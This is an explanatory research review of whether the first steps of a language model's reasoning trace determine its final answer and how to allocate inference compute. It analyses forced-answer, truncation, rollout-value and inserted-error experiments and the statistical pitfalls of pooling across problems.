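# How much the first steps of a model's reasoning determine its final answer, and where inference compute is best spent

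## What it means for early reasoning to determine an answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, may include a plan, calculations, second thoughts and checks, and can run to more than ten thousand words on a hard problem. The model writes it in order, and everything already written becomes input for what comes next. A bad assumption or a good idea in the opening lines can therefore determine whether the whole solution succeeds.

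How much the opening of a model's reasoning determines its answer affects how best to use compute. If the first few hundred words largely decide whether the answer is right, it is better to try several openings than to continue a poor one. But if they have little influence, judging attempts by their openings will lead to good ones being thrown away.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026 on small and mid-sized open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) solving mathematics problems. Researchers rely on open-weight models because many of the experiments place text inside the model's own reasoning, which the interfaces of closed commercial models generally do not allow (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*).

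### How a model writes a trace

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a random process. Each draw depends on the question and all earlier tokens, and the process stops at a special end token or a length limit.

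The same question gets different traces because each token is drawn at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the traces differ, because the software divides the token scores by it before computing the probabilities. If there are two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. Always taking the top-scoring token in principle removes the randomness and leaves a single trace.

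One trace may start a geometry problem with coordinates and another with similar triangles, and the model then continues each from different input. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible outputs as a tree. The question is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and each finished output is a leaf. A prefix is the question plus the reasoning written so far, and it corresponds to a point in the tree. A rollout is one sampled continuation from a prefix to a final answer.

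An early mistake does not necessarily make the final answer wrong, even though later steps depend on earlier text. In the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the error after each step as the previous error multiplied by some factor, plus any new error the step adds. The early mistake fades if the factor is below one and can grow if it is above one. They offer this as a way of thinking rather than a measured law, but it shows why experiments are needed to find out whether early mistakes fade or grow.

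### Where the computation can go

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, which studies mostly measure in generated tokens. Hariri and colleagues distinguish three ways to use more of it.

One way to spend more inference compute is to make a single trace longer, for instance by suppressing the end token so that the model keeps writing. The model works on only one attempt at a time, so if it starts from a misconception, it can recover only by revising its reasoning later in the same trace.

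Another approach is to sample many complete traces and combine them. Majority voting, the simplest method, returns the most common final answer. This makes the result less dependent on chance in sampling, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the traces share. As Cai and colleagues note, extra sampling can reduce the variability and leave a systematic error unchanged.

Compute can also go into partial traces. Branching means sampling several different continuations from the same prefix. Early pruning means starting many traces, scoring their beginnings and finishing only the best-scored ones. The scores often come from a process reward model, a separate model trained to rate partial reasoning. Beam search, as *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, maintains a set of promising partial traces and keeps updating the set as writing proceeds.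 All methods that discard prefixes run the same risk: once a search has dropped every prefix that leads to a correct answer, no later computation can bring that answer back. (The names are not standard. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute* divides the field into parallel, sequential and hybrid methods, with some tree searches under "sequential".)

### Three claims and their experiments

The claim that the beginning of a trace determines the answer may mean that the beginning predicts the answer, that changing the beginning would change the answer, or that the answer is fixed by the time the beginning ends. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own experiment.

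To test whether early reasoning predicts the answer, an experimenter samples many traces, records a feature of each beginning, and checks whether it correlates with the final result. Liao and colleagues cut each trace after its first step, made the model answer from that step alone, and compared the correctness of this early answer with that of the full trace's answer. They did not alter the reasoning in the traces, so the result can show only an association.

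Testing whether the start of a model's reasoning affects its answer requires changing the start. In a separate experiment, Liao and colleagues took the model's own write-up of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that gave the answer away, and replaced the correct number in the remaining text with one that was off by 1 or 10. They put this text at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue, using the unaltered text as the comparison. Because this is an intervention, a difference in accuracy between the two versions is an effect of the altered number.

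Truncation tests whether the answer is already fixed by stopping the trace at various points, asking for the answer immediately, and seeing when it stops changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measure the answer's probability at the end of every step. They typically find a sharp transition from temporary guesses to a stable answer, which they call the commitment boundary, and the steps after it do not change the answer's probability. The boundary does not have to come early. In a truncation experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 5% of the traces that ended with the correct answer would have given it if stopped after the first step.

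Early reasoning can determine an answer in one of these three senses without doing so in the others. A hesitant opening may predict failure only because hard problems produce hesitant openings. A forced answer can also be wrong when the outcome is nearly certain. A model that has chosen the right method but done none of the arithmetic will fail if stopped but will probably succeed if allowed to continue, so a truncation test that demands an immediate answer would count that trace as undecided.

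### Value and advantage

The value of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it ends in the correct answer. The advantage of a step is the value after the step minus the value before it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) borrows both terms from reinforcement learning.

Researchers can't read these numbers directly from the model, so they estimate them by sampling. Du and colleagues draw 50 rollouts at each step of a trace and count how many reach the target answer. In one geometry problem, a step that found a sign error in a point's position raised the estimate from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. An earlier step in the same trace proposed looking for an error in very similar words but did not change the estimate.

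The target answer does not have to be the correct one. Du and colleagues mostly use the answer that the original trace gave, right or wrong, and track its probability from the first step to the last. The choice of target matters for the claim that an answer is fixed. If the probability of a correct answer has fallen to zero, the model will fail, but its rollouts may still give many different wrong answers.

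A steady value also doesn't mean that the answer is settled. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which every prefix has the same value p, somewhere between 0 and 1, until the model samples the final answer. The outcome therefore stays uncertain until the end, even though the value never changes along the way. An answer is fixed when its own value is close to 1.

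Advantage also differs from necessity. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it can solve reliably from any point. The step that works out a sub-expression has zero advantage because the model was going to succeed anyway, but if that step is replaced with a false one, the model may well get the answer wrong. An intervention can therefore do great damage at a point where the model's own step had not changed its chance of success.

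The results also depend on how many tokens each rollout is allowed. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut the traces of two small models at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and allowed each rollout 1,024 tokens of further reasoning. In some traces, success jumped suddenly at the point where the remaining work began to fit within that allowance, which can look like a moment of insight. With 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from a prefix of only 16 tokens. Bulut therefore compares each rollout with a fresh start that has the same total number of tokens. Under the study's rules, the prefix itself, rather than the token allowance, accounted for success in only one of 178 combinations of problem and model.

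### How much of the outcome a step settles

Fix one problem. Let R be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let V_t be the value of the prefix after t steps, with V_0 the value of the question alone. From any prefix the model may write various next steps, each with some probability. Sorting all the rollouts by the step they begin with cannot change their overall success rate, so the current value is the average of the possible next values, weighted by how likely each step is:

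E[V_(t+1) | prefix after t steps] = V_t

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The average advantage of the next step is therefore exactly zero. Individual steps can raise or lower the value, but the value before each step already averages over everything the model might write next. This holds only when the model samples steps from its usual distribution. Sampling several steps and keeping the best is an attempt to beat that average.

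The law of total variance now splits the uncertainty about the outcome into two parts:

Var(R) = Var(V_t) + E[V_t(1 − V_t)]

The first term on the right is the variation between prefixes, or how far the chances of success differ depending on what the model has written in its first t steps. The second is the uncertainty that remains after those steps. The share of the outcome that the first t steps have settled is therefore

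Var(V_t) / Var(R)

The share of variance settled is 0 before the first step and 1 once the answer is out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, a method for training reasoning models, prove the related result that the expected squared advantages of all the steps add up to Var(R), which equals V_0(1 − V_0) and is at most one quarter. Because the total variance is fixed and the share settled can only rise as the trace goes on, any variance the opening settles leaves less for later steps to settle.

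For example, a model's first step on a problem might pick plan A with probability 0.4 and plan B with probability 0.6. Plan A leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and plan B 20% of the time.

- Overall success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.
- The variance of the outcome is 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496.
- Plan A has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.48 = 0.42, and plan B one of 0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28.
- The variance settled by the first step is 0.4 × 0.42² + 0.6 × 0.28² = 0.1176.
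- The share is 0.1176 / 0.2496, or 47%.

The first step is a good predictor here. Predicting success after plan A and failure after plan B is right 84% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting failure. Switching from plan B to plan A also raises the success rate by 70 percentage points. But the first step does not fully determine the outcome, because one in ten plan A traces fails and one in five plan B traces succeeds. Later steps account for more than half of the variance in outcomes.

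The share of variance that the first step explains also depends on how often the model takes each route. Suppose it picked plan A 99% of the time. Switching plans would have the same effect as before, but the first step would explain only about 5% of the variance, because the model would rarely choose another plan. An experiment that forces a model into a rare bad start can therefore show a large effect that explains few of the model's ordinary failures.

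Estimating the share takes many rollouts per prefix, because sampling noise makes prefixes look more different than they are. In the example, the noise would raise the expected estimate from 47% to about 60% with four rollouts per prefix, but only to 48% with 50.

### Why the problem has to stay fixed

All of this concerns one problem at a time. Many studies pool traces from many problems, which mixes the effect of the opening with differences in problem difficulty.

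Suppose half of the traces come from an easy problem that the model solves 95% of the time and half from a hard one that it solves 5% of the time, and that the opening makes no difference in either. Pooled success is 50%, so the pooled variance is 0.25. The prefixes have values of 0.95 and 0.05, so the variance between them is 0.2025. The formula therefore gives 81% as the share of the outcome settled by the opening, even though the true share within each problem is zero and the opening only shows which problem the model is working on.

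The same thing happens with AUROC, the usual score for predictors of correctness. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Bulut shows that a pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two AUROCs, one for pairs of traces from the same problem and one for pairs from different problems. With one trace per problem, the pooled figure includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem. Even with several traces per problem, such comparisons are scarce. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that 99% of the correct–incorrect pairs in its data came from different questions. One of its measures of the model's certainty scored 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question, but the pooled score was 0.799, so the weaker result barely affected it.

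Comparing attempts at the same question can greatly reduce how well early reasoning appears to predict success. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes that a signal of eventual success appears within the first few reasoning tokens and remains when the sample is balanced for difficulty, but balancing is a weaker control than comparing attempts at the same question. When Bulut closely reconstructed an early-prediction result of this general kind on public data, the AUROC after four tokens was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496, roughly chance, within problems. A difficulty score computed without the trace reached 0.873 on 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 outputs.

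*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 traces per question from four open-weight models and found a similar drop. Its predictors, which read the model's internal activations, averaged between 0.66 and 0.72 across questions, depending on the benchmark, but only between 0.51 and 0.55 among traces for the same question. The value of a prefix may still vary in ways these predictors miss, but the results mean that a high score pooled across questions is poor evidence that the opening matters.

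Liao and colleagues partly address this by dropping questions on which all 64 sampled traces were right or all were wrong, and by reporting results separately for three bands of difficulty. Questions within each band still differ in difficulty.

### What counts as a first step

The word "step" has no agreed meaning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats each sentence as a step. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) splits the reasoning at paragraph breaks. Du and colleagues do the same and get from dozens of steps to more than a thousand per trace. Yang and colleagues merge paragraphs into pieces of 160 to 480 tokens.

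Liao and colleagues define the first step in two ways in the same paper. In their correlational test, it runs until the model writes "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. They used the same rule to build a collection of faulty first steps, which range from 344 to 3,928 tokens and average 1,355. For early pruning, they switch to a fixed 512 tokens because the word may appear late or never and they need to limit compute.

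Because the settled share can only rise along a trace, a longer "first step" settles at least as much as a shorter one it contains. Suppose the opening sentence restates the question and the choice of method comes 300 tokens later. A study that treats the first sentence as the first step may find that it settles almost nothing, while a study that uses the first 512 tokens finds that they settle a great deal. Both findings would be correct, but their figures cannot be compared directly.

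Numbering the steps does not solve the problem either, because "Step 2" may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another, as He and colleagues observe. Statistics about typical steps also depend on how the reasoning is divided. Du and colleagues find that only about 2% of steps shift the value by more than 0.1 in their smallest model with extended thinking turned off. They treat each paragraph as a step, and longer steps would probably have given a higher percentage.

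## How well the beginning predicts the final answer

Liao and colleagues make the most direct case that many of a reasoning model's failures come from flaws at the beginning of a trace rather than from mistakes in the middle. Part of their evidence is correlational. The first step resembles the conclusion, and a model that would be wrong if it had to answer after its first step is more likely to be wrong at the end. Question difficulty could explain much of this pattern, because hard questions make both the early and the final answer more likely to be wrong.

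### The first step resembles the conclusion

Liao and colleagues gave five models 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They split each reasoning trace into steps, either with GPT-5 or at words such as "Alternatively", and removed opening text that only restated the question. They then compared each step with the conclusion the model wrote after reasoning, using an embedding model, which represents texts with similar content as nearby vectors. In all five models, the first step was the most similar to the conclusion. Similarity then dropped sharply and stayed roughly level for the rest of the trace.

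This is weak evidence of influence. First steps and conclusions both usually introduce the problem's quantities and the method, while the middle of a trace is full of algebra and abandoned ideas. The paper describes removing restated question text from the traces but not from the conclusions, and its example of a conclusion opens with the side lengths of the triangle in the question. Similarity also has little to do with correctness, because changing the answer from 113 to 103 at the end of a page of geometry would barely change the page's vector.

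The similarity test is also the only one that includes a closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liao and colleagues write in the abstract that the phenomenon appears in both open and closed models, but they ran their other tests of the first step only on open-weight models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. For closed models, they therefore show that the first step resembles the conclusion, but they did not test whether its correctness predicts the result.

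### Answers forced after the first step

In the stronger test, Liao and colleagues used 64 traces per question and forced the model to answer after the first step, which ended at the first "Alternatively". For each model, they dropped the questions it always or never solved, which left 38 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 37 for Qwen3-8B. The table gives final-answer accuracy, in percent, for each of their three difficulty bands.

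| Share of the question's traces that end correctly | DeepSeek 7B, forced answer right | DeepSeek 7B, forced answer wrong | Qwen3-8B, forced answer right | Qwen3-8B, forced answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 56.7 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 11.9 |
| 33% to 67% | 80.2 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Above 67% | 97.2 | 63.9 | 89.8 | 84.9 |
| All questions kept | 79.7 | 39.7 | 68.5 | 56.7 |

The headline result comes from the DeepSeek model, whose final accuracy is 40 points lower when the forced answer is wrong than when it is right. The gap is 43 points on the hardest questions and 33 on the easiest. An appendix presents the Qwen3-8B results as further support. Accuracy is also lower there when the forced answer is wrong, but by only 12 points overall and about 5 within each difficulty band.

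For Qwen3-8B, the overall gap shrinks from 12 to 5 when the comparison is limited to problems of similar difficulty, so difficulty accounts for more than half of it.

Questions within a band still differ in difficulty, so a right forced answer might only indicate an easier question. If that were so, traces with a right forced answer in the hardest band would average at most 33% correct, apart from luck in sampling, because no question in that band has more than 33% of its traces correct. In the DeepSeek model they average 56.7%. In the middle band they average 80.2%, above the maximum of 67%. In the easiest band, traces with a wrong forced answer average 63.9%, below the minimum of 67%. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the DeepSeek result, and the forced answer helps to separate good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

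All six banded Qwen3-8B figures fall within these limits. Differences in difficulty within each band could account for the whole 5-point gap, though the figures don't prove that they do.

It is not clear why the two models differ so much. Qwen3-8B writes more after its first step, which may give it more chances to recover from a bad start. It writes about 11,400 tokens when the forced answer is right and 12,500 when it is wrong, compared with 8,200 and 11,300 for the DeepSeek model. The steps are split at the word "Alternatively", which may also matter. The word appears about 14 times per question in the DeepSeek model's output and 20 times in Qwen3-8B's, but in a trace without it, the "first step" is the entire reasoning, and the forced answer is close to being the final answer. A few such traces would strengthen the correlation without being evidence that the beginning predicts the final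 answer.

Liao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.60 between the correctness of the forced answer and that of the final answer. This is too high for individual traces from the 38 questions in the table, where final accuracies of 79.7% and 39.7% limit the correlation to about 0.41, however often the forced answer is right. They say the 0.60 covers all questions, so it probably includes the 22 that the DeepSeek model always or never solved. On those, the final outcome depends only on the question.

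Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one variable that the other accounts for. The correctness of the forced answer therefore accounts for at most 17% of the variance in the DeepSeek model's outcomes on the 38 questions, and part of that still comes from differences between questions. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation is at most 0.12, so the share is at most 1.5%. The full text of the first step may predict outcomes better than the correctness of the forced answer alone.

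The paper extends the comparison to five more DeepSeek and Qwen models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and again finds higher accuracy after a correct forced answer. It doesn't split those results by difficulty, so it's unclear whether the larger models behave more like the DeepSeek 7B model or like Qwen3-8B.

### Signals in the first few tokens

Other studies predict success from much shorter beginnings, using the model's internal activations. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, a probe (a small classifier that reads these activations) reaches an AUROC of 0.84 after only four reasoning tokens. That is about the length of "Okay, so I", so the model can hardly have written down a choice of method. Within each group of similarly difficult questions, the probe's accuracy stays nearly constant as the prefix grows to 512 tokens. If the probe were measuring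 the quality of the reasoning, its accuracy should improve as more reasoning appears. The paper attributes the nearly constant accuracy partly to how easy the question is.

Bulut tested whether early signals improve on predictions made before the model starts writing. The baseline predictor used only information available at that point, such as the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, the question's length and the model's identity. A second predictor also used fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including how uncertain the model was about each next token. Bulut fixed the rules in advance and evaluated both predictors once on held-out problems. The AUROC was 0.83 for the baseline and 0.85 with the early signals, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.17.

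That result does not rule out a gain, because the held-out set had only 17 problems and two small models, and the interval leaves room for a moderate benefit. Other results suggest there is a real signal. The drop that He and colleagues found when comparing attempts at the same question had one exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose AUROC on grade-school arithmetic problems fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. The same researchers also trained scorers on pairs of right and wrong traces for the same question, and these ranked attempts better than the standard probes did. Some of the weakness may therefore come from how researchers train probes rather than from a lack of information in the trace.

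### Following the value through a trace

Du and colleagues measured the value at every step with rollouts, which don't depend on a probe or a forced answer. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and sampled 10 responses per problem from three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) with its extended "thinking" mode off. They also ran the smallest model on three of the benchmarks with thinking on.

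Even with 50 rollouts per step, the estimates are noisy. If the true value is 0.5 at two neighbouring steps, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the smallest change that Du and colleagues want to detect. Reliably detecting a change of that size from two neighbouring steps would take about 392 rollouts at each.

Du and colleagues solve this by looking for changepoints, where the value moves to a new level and stays there. An algorithm divides the series of estimates into flat segments, choosing the division that best fits the data after a penalty for each boundary. They set the penalty so that the algorithm places a boundary in at most 2% of simulated series with no real change. All the rollouts within a segment count towards the estimate of its level, so the estimate for a 25-step segment uses 1,250 rollouts.

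A step counts as consequential if it passes two further checks. The probability that the value changed by more than 0.1 must be at least 95%, and the data must be sufficient to attribute the change to that one step. Of 17,310 boundaries, 7,563 passed, with a median change of about 0.31. When Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half, 97% to 99% of the changes found in one half reappeared in the other. When they tested each step separately, only 10% to 36% of the results reappeared.

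The method works less well when the value rises gradually. In simulations where a rise took five steps, it attributed a consequential change to a single step in 81% of cases. Gradual rises appear uncommon in the real traces, though more common with thinking on.

Consequential steps are rare, but on the AIME problems almost every response without thinking has at least one. They often come after the beginning. In wrong answers from the 1.7B model without thinking, the step that states the final answer was the kind most often consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that this model often makes up a wrong answer at the end instead of working towards it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures mostly start at the beginning.

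### Six patterns of success and failure

Du and colleagues also sort whole responses by how the value moves. They call it "high" when they can be confident that it exceeds 0.5, which takes at least 32 successes in 50 rollouts. There are six patterns:

- *High throughout*: the value is high at every step.
- *Gradual climb*: it starts below high and ends high, with no single step making up half of the rise.
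- *Sudden climb*: it starts below high and ends high, and one step accounts for at least half of the rise.
- *Dip and recover*: it starts and ends high but falls below high in between.
- *Reached high but ends low*: it is high at some point but not at the end.
- *Never high*: no step has a high value.

When value is defined as the chance of a correct answer, better performance comes mainly from more responses whose value is high throughout, and recoveries partway through a trace contribute little. The share of responses with high value throughout rises from 24% to 61% when the 1.7B model switches to thinking mode, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models without thinking. The share of responses whose value is never high falls by almost as much.

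Du and colleagues interpret this as a strong chance of success before the first reasoning step. On this reading, the result reflects the model and the question, and doesn't show that the model wrote a good opening or that the beginning decides everything. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, the variance of the outcome is only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a question it solves half the time, which leaves very little variation for the opening or any other part of the trace to explain.

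The 61% also depends on which responses the study includes. To save computation, Du and colleagues left out thinking traces with more than 600 steps, about 19% of the total, and these probably came mostly from hard problems. One of the three benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. If the filter removed none of its 300 responses, they make up 41% of those that remain.

For responses that end in a wrong answer, Du and colleagues also track the chance of giving that particular wrong answer. This chance is high throughout in only 1% to 3% of such responses without thinking, and in 12.4% with thinking. With thinking, it rises gradually in 59% of these responses and suddenly in 24%. Without thinking, sudden rises (48% to 56%) are somewhat more common than gradual ones (39% to 46%).

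These results are consistent because a model that is almost certain to fail can still give different wrong answers. When a problem is too hard for the model, the beginning predicts failure, but a better beginning might or might not help.

A change to the prompt can also determine an answer before the reasoning starts. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7B model, with thinking on, 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. They chose posts where readers strongly agreed that the poster was in the wrong. When they added a sentence to each prompt saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the share of answers that matched the expert's opinion rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

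### The guess before the reasoning

Even when a model's success on a problem can be predicted before it starts reasoning, it may still need the reasoning to find the answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what three models would answer without reasoning. For each question, they closed the reasoning section immediately, asked for an answer, and repeated this 64 times with varied prompts. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common immediate answer was right for 3.3% of the questions, while its answers after reasoning were right for 76.7%. For the other two models, accuracy rose from zero to 73.3% and 63.3%.

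The guess does seem to affect how long the model reasons. Dang and colleagues split the questions by how far the models' immediate guesses were from their final answers. Across the tasks in their main results, traces in the half with larger differences were 21% to 43% longer. They argue that difficulty isn't the reason, because the models took about equally long to reach their first answer in both halves and spent the extra tokens afterwards. The comparison is less convincing for AIME, where the difference is the numerical distance between guess and answer, so a question whose answer is 900 will usually show a larger difference than one whose answer is 20, whatever the model's initial guess.

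In one of two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer in its reasoning, then let it continue from what it had already written. The remaining reasoning shrank by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on two letter-counting tasks and rose on three harder sets, including from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem. This shows that having the question in view prolongs the reasoning. It doesn't isolate the effect of having already reached an answer, because deleting the question also removes what the model would need to check its work.

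The other intervention changed the guess itself. The task was to count how many times a letter occurs in a word. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 rephrased statements of either a right or a wrong answer to one question, then tested it on that question. They compared it with models fine-tuned on statements about other questions. Training on a wrong answer made the reasoning 28% longer and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. Training on a right answer made the reasoning 31% shorter and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

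This is causal evidence that a guess formed before any reasoning can change the final answer, at least in one model on a simple task. But the model still gave the right answer most of the time after training on a wrong one, and the larger effect was on how much it reasoned.

### What prediction alone supports

A predictor that works across questions can help decide how much compute to give each one. A system could give more attempts to questions that look hard, or fewer to those that look hopeless, without knowing whether the opening affects the final answer. Bulut's results suggest that a difficulty estimate made before generation may guide these choices about as well.

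Choosing between attempts at the same question requires a predictor that can distinguish them. Suppose a model solves a question half the time, and a system samples two attempts and keeps the one with the higher early score. The success rate rises from 50% to 52.5% if the score's within-question AUROC is 0.55, and to 65% if it is 0.80. Because the score only has to predict success, early pruning can be useful even if a bad opening predicts failure without causing it. But the score must be available without the answer key, which rules out the forced-answer test because it sorts traces by whether the early answer was correct.

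The opening of a model's reasoning may predict the final answer even if correcting the opening wouldn't correct the answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to detect wrong reasoning from a model's activations and reached an AUROC above 0.9 in five of nine models, but its subtitle describes the signal as "diagnostic, not causal".

Being able to predict the final answer from the beginning also doesn't show that models are bad at correcting themselves, though Liao and colleagues draw that conclusion from the forced answers. A forced answer may be wrong because the reasoning was unfinished rather than because it contained an error. The DeepSeek model still reached the right answer in 40% of the traces whose forced answer was wrong, and in 64% of such traces on the easiest questions. To find out how well models recover from a bad beginning, researchers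 have to give them one and keep the question the same.

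## What happens when the model is given a wrong beginning

Researchers test how well a model recovers from a bad start by placing text at the beginning of its reasoning, leaving the reasoning section open, and letting the model continue as if it had written the text itself. Models can lose most of their accuracy when the text states a wrong answer or works on a different problem, but they usually lose much less when it is the kind of flawed opening that a model writes in normal use.

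### A correct solution with the wrong answer

Liao and colleagues report the largest effect in their altered-number test, where they changed the answer in a correct solution by 1 or 10 before inserting the solution. The DeepSeek 7B model then answered correctly 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the inserted solution was unaltered. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 37.0% of the time with the altered solution and 71.4% with the unaltered one. They conclude that even minor errors early in the reasoning can greatly affect the final answer.

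The inserted text is closer to a full solution than a beginning. In the example, a geometry problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a length. The text works through the solution, finds that the length is 100/13, and ends by adding 100 and 13. The unaltered version gives 113 and the altered version gives 103, so the only mistake is in the last line.

The DeepSeek model also seems to have treated the text as a nearly finished solution. It wrote about 1,100 tokens after the altered version and 950 after the unaltered one, compared with at least 8,000 after the first step in its ordinary traces. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 tokens in both conditions and lost 34 points, while the DeepSeek model lost 66. This again fits the idea that longer reasoning helps recovery, but two models are too few to tell.

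It is also odd that Qwen3-8B scored only 71.4% when given a correct solution. Liao and colleagues ended each insertion with "Alternatively", which may have prompted the model to try another approach even when the inserted work was correct.

### Whether models just copy the answer

A model could fail this test by copying the number it has just read, without being misled by any reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* tests for copying in ten open-weight models, including the two that Liao and colleagues used. The models received grade-school math problems with finished solutions in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the wrong answer 98% of the time, Qwen3-8B 73%, Qwen3-14B 48%, and Qwen2.5-32B only 1%.

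In a separate run that also varied whether the reasoning was correct, the answer line affected Qwen3-8B's accuracy far more than the steps that led to it. The model was right 99% of the time when corrupted reasoning ended in the correct answer, but only 35% when correct reasoning ended in a wrong one.

The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when the same experiment put it in a header before the question. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with an explicit answer, but by only 4 points when the answer line was removed.

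Liao and colleagues altered the answer itself, which is also the last number the model reads before continuing. The drop in accuracy could therefore come largely from copying that number, and it doesn't show that a bad assumption or a poor choice of method would do the same damage. The two experiments aren't identical, because Liao and colleagues used harder problems and left the models room to keep reasoning. A cleaner test would put the error in an early step and leave the answer out.

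### A single slip in the arithmetic

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, for each question in GSM8K and in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They placed the error at the start of the tested model's reasoning, then checked both the conclusion of that reasoning and the answer the model gave afterwards.

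When a model was given a wrong beginning, its reasoning and its final answer often disagreed. In one example, the error carried through the reasoning and led to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. Three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the correct answer after reasoning to a wrong one in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K cases, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%.

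Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly more often, in 43% of the GSM8K cases and 82% of the MATH500 cases. Including cases where only the final answer was right, it answered about 63% of the GSM8K questions and 93% of the MATH500 questions correctly, compared with 96% and 98% without the inserted error. The error lowered its accuracy by 33 points on GSM8K but only about 6 on MATH500, the harder set, perhaps because the model reasons for longer on harder problems.

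Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it. A simpler explanation is that the models solve the problem again while writing the final response. To rule this out, the researchers hid the question in one test and, in another, made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". In both tests, models still gave right answers after wrong reasoning. But the reasoning contains the numbers from the question, so a model could still redo the calculation.

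### The LaBoR benchmark

Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark called LaBoR, after the title of their paper, from first steps that a model had written without interference. They made it in five stages:

1. They collected 100 competition questions, most of them from AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.
2. The DeepSeek 7B model wrote up to eight first steps for each question, each ending where the model wrote "Alternatively". They dropped attempts that never used the word, which left 667.
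3. They made the same model answer immediately after each first step and dropped the steps that gave a right answer, which left 495.
4. They let this model and a 14B model from the same family continue from each remaining step. If either reached the right answer, they dropped the step, which left 301.
5. They kept one step at random for each question, which left 53.

They then tested eight open-weight models on the 53 questions, with and without the inserted step. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy. Only Qwen3-235B-A22B, the most accurate model at 47.2%, lost nothing.

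The losses are small, about two to six of the 53 questions per model. If a model answers each question once, a score near 47% has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single drop is strong evidence. The fact that most of the models' scores fell is more convincing. Two models fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost more than the original (9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7), but they also started with higher scores and so had further to fall.

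In the fourth stage, Liao and colleagues kept only steps from which two models failed to recover, so these steps are probably more harmful than a typical bad start. This would make the drops too large, especially for models similar to the two used as filters.

But the same filter also favors hard questions, whether or not the step does harm. Suppose a first step has no effect on how often both models solve a question. If each model gets one try and solves the question 20% of the time, both will fail 64% of the time and the step will stay in the benchmark. If each solves it 80% of the time, the step will stay only 4% of the time. The benchmark therefore overrepresents questions that models would often get wrong anyway, which limits how much the inserted step can lower accuracy. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

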